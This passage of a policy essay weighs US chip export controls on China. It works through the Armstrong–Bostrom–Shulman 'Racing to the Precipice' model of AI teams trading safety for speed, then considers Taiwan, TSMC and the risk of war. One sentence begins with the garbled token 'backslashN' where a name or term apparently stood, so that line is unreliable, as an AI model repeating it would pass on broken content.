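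Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. Let s be the chance that the leader's AI causes no disaster, Δ the leader's advantage in capability, and e how much each team dislikes the other winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Suppose each team knows how capable the other is. The follower can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if that is worth no more than the (1 − e)s it expects from letting the leader win:

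s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which gives s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore adopt a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. If Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, that level is 0.6. If denial raises Δ to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the leader can be completely safe. But if denial also makes the two sides so hostile that e rises to 1, the level stays at 0.6. If e rises to 1 and Δ rises only to 0.4, the level falls to 0.4.

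Supporters and critics are in effect arguing about which of the two numbers denial changes more. Supporters can point to Nvidia's growing production lead over Huawei, while critics can cite China's retaliatory limits on minerals and its drive to replace foreign tools, which suggest that Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back permanently. Nobody has measured either number well enough to settle the argument. The model also leaves out races between companies in the same country.

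Export controls could also give Washington something to trade for limits on dangerous AI. So far it has eased them only in return for rare earths and other commercial concessions, and easing them is worth less to China as Chinese substitutes improve. backslashN raises another problem for any agreement that relies on counting chips. If a leading model needs fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, inspectors have to track much smaller groups of chips.

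### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, and some people believe this protects the island, because a war would cut China off from chips it needs. If so, banning sales to China weakens that protection. China provided about a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and about a tenth in 2024, and much of the fall came from losing Huawei as a customer. China still has something to lose, because TSMC can make advanced phone chips for Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List.

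The change looks small next to the other costs of a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7% in the first year, or about $3 trillion. TSMC's sales to China were worth roughly $10 billion in 2024. Even if each dollar of chips supported $20 of other production (an illustrative figure), losing them would cost $200 billion, about 7% of the $3 trillion. Chinese leaders also want Taiwan for political reasons unrelated to chips.

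A more serious worry is that a war would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. Nvidia depends on TSMC, while Huawei now gets most of its processor dies from SMIC. If a war stopped nine-tenths of Nvidia's production and left Huawei's unchanged, the ratio of Nvidia's production to Huawei's would fall from 26 to 2.6. Huawei's production would probably suffer too, because SMIC would lose its foreign parts and engineers. New fabs outside Taiwan would reduce the danger for the United States, which is one way investment at home makes denial safer.

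Critics also compare the chip controls to the American oil embargo of 1941, which gave Japan a reason to attack before its reserves ran out. A state that expects to fall further behind each year may prefer to fight early. But China's forces can fight without new AI processors, while Japan's navy could not sail without oil. Chinese leaders would have a comparable reason to attack early only if they believed that AI was about to decide the balance of power. Washington also has the most reason to deny China chips if it believes this.
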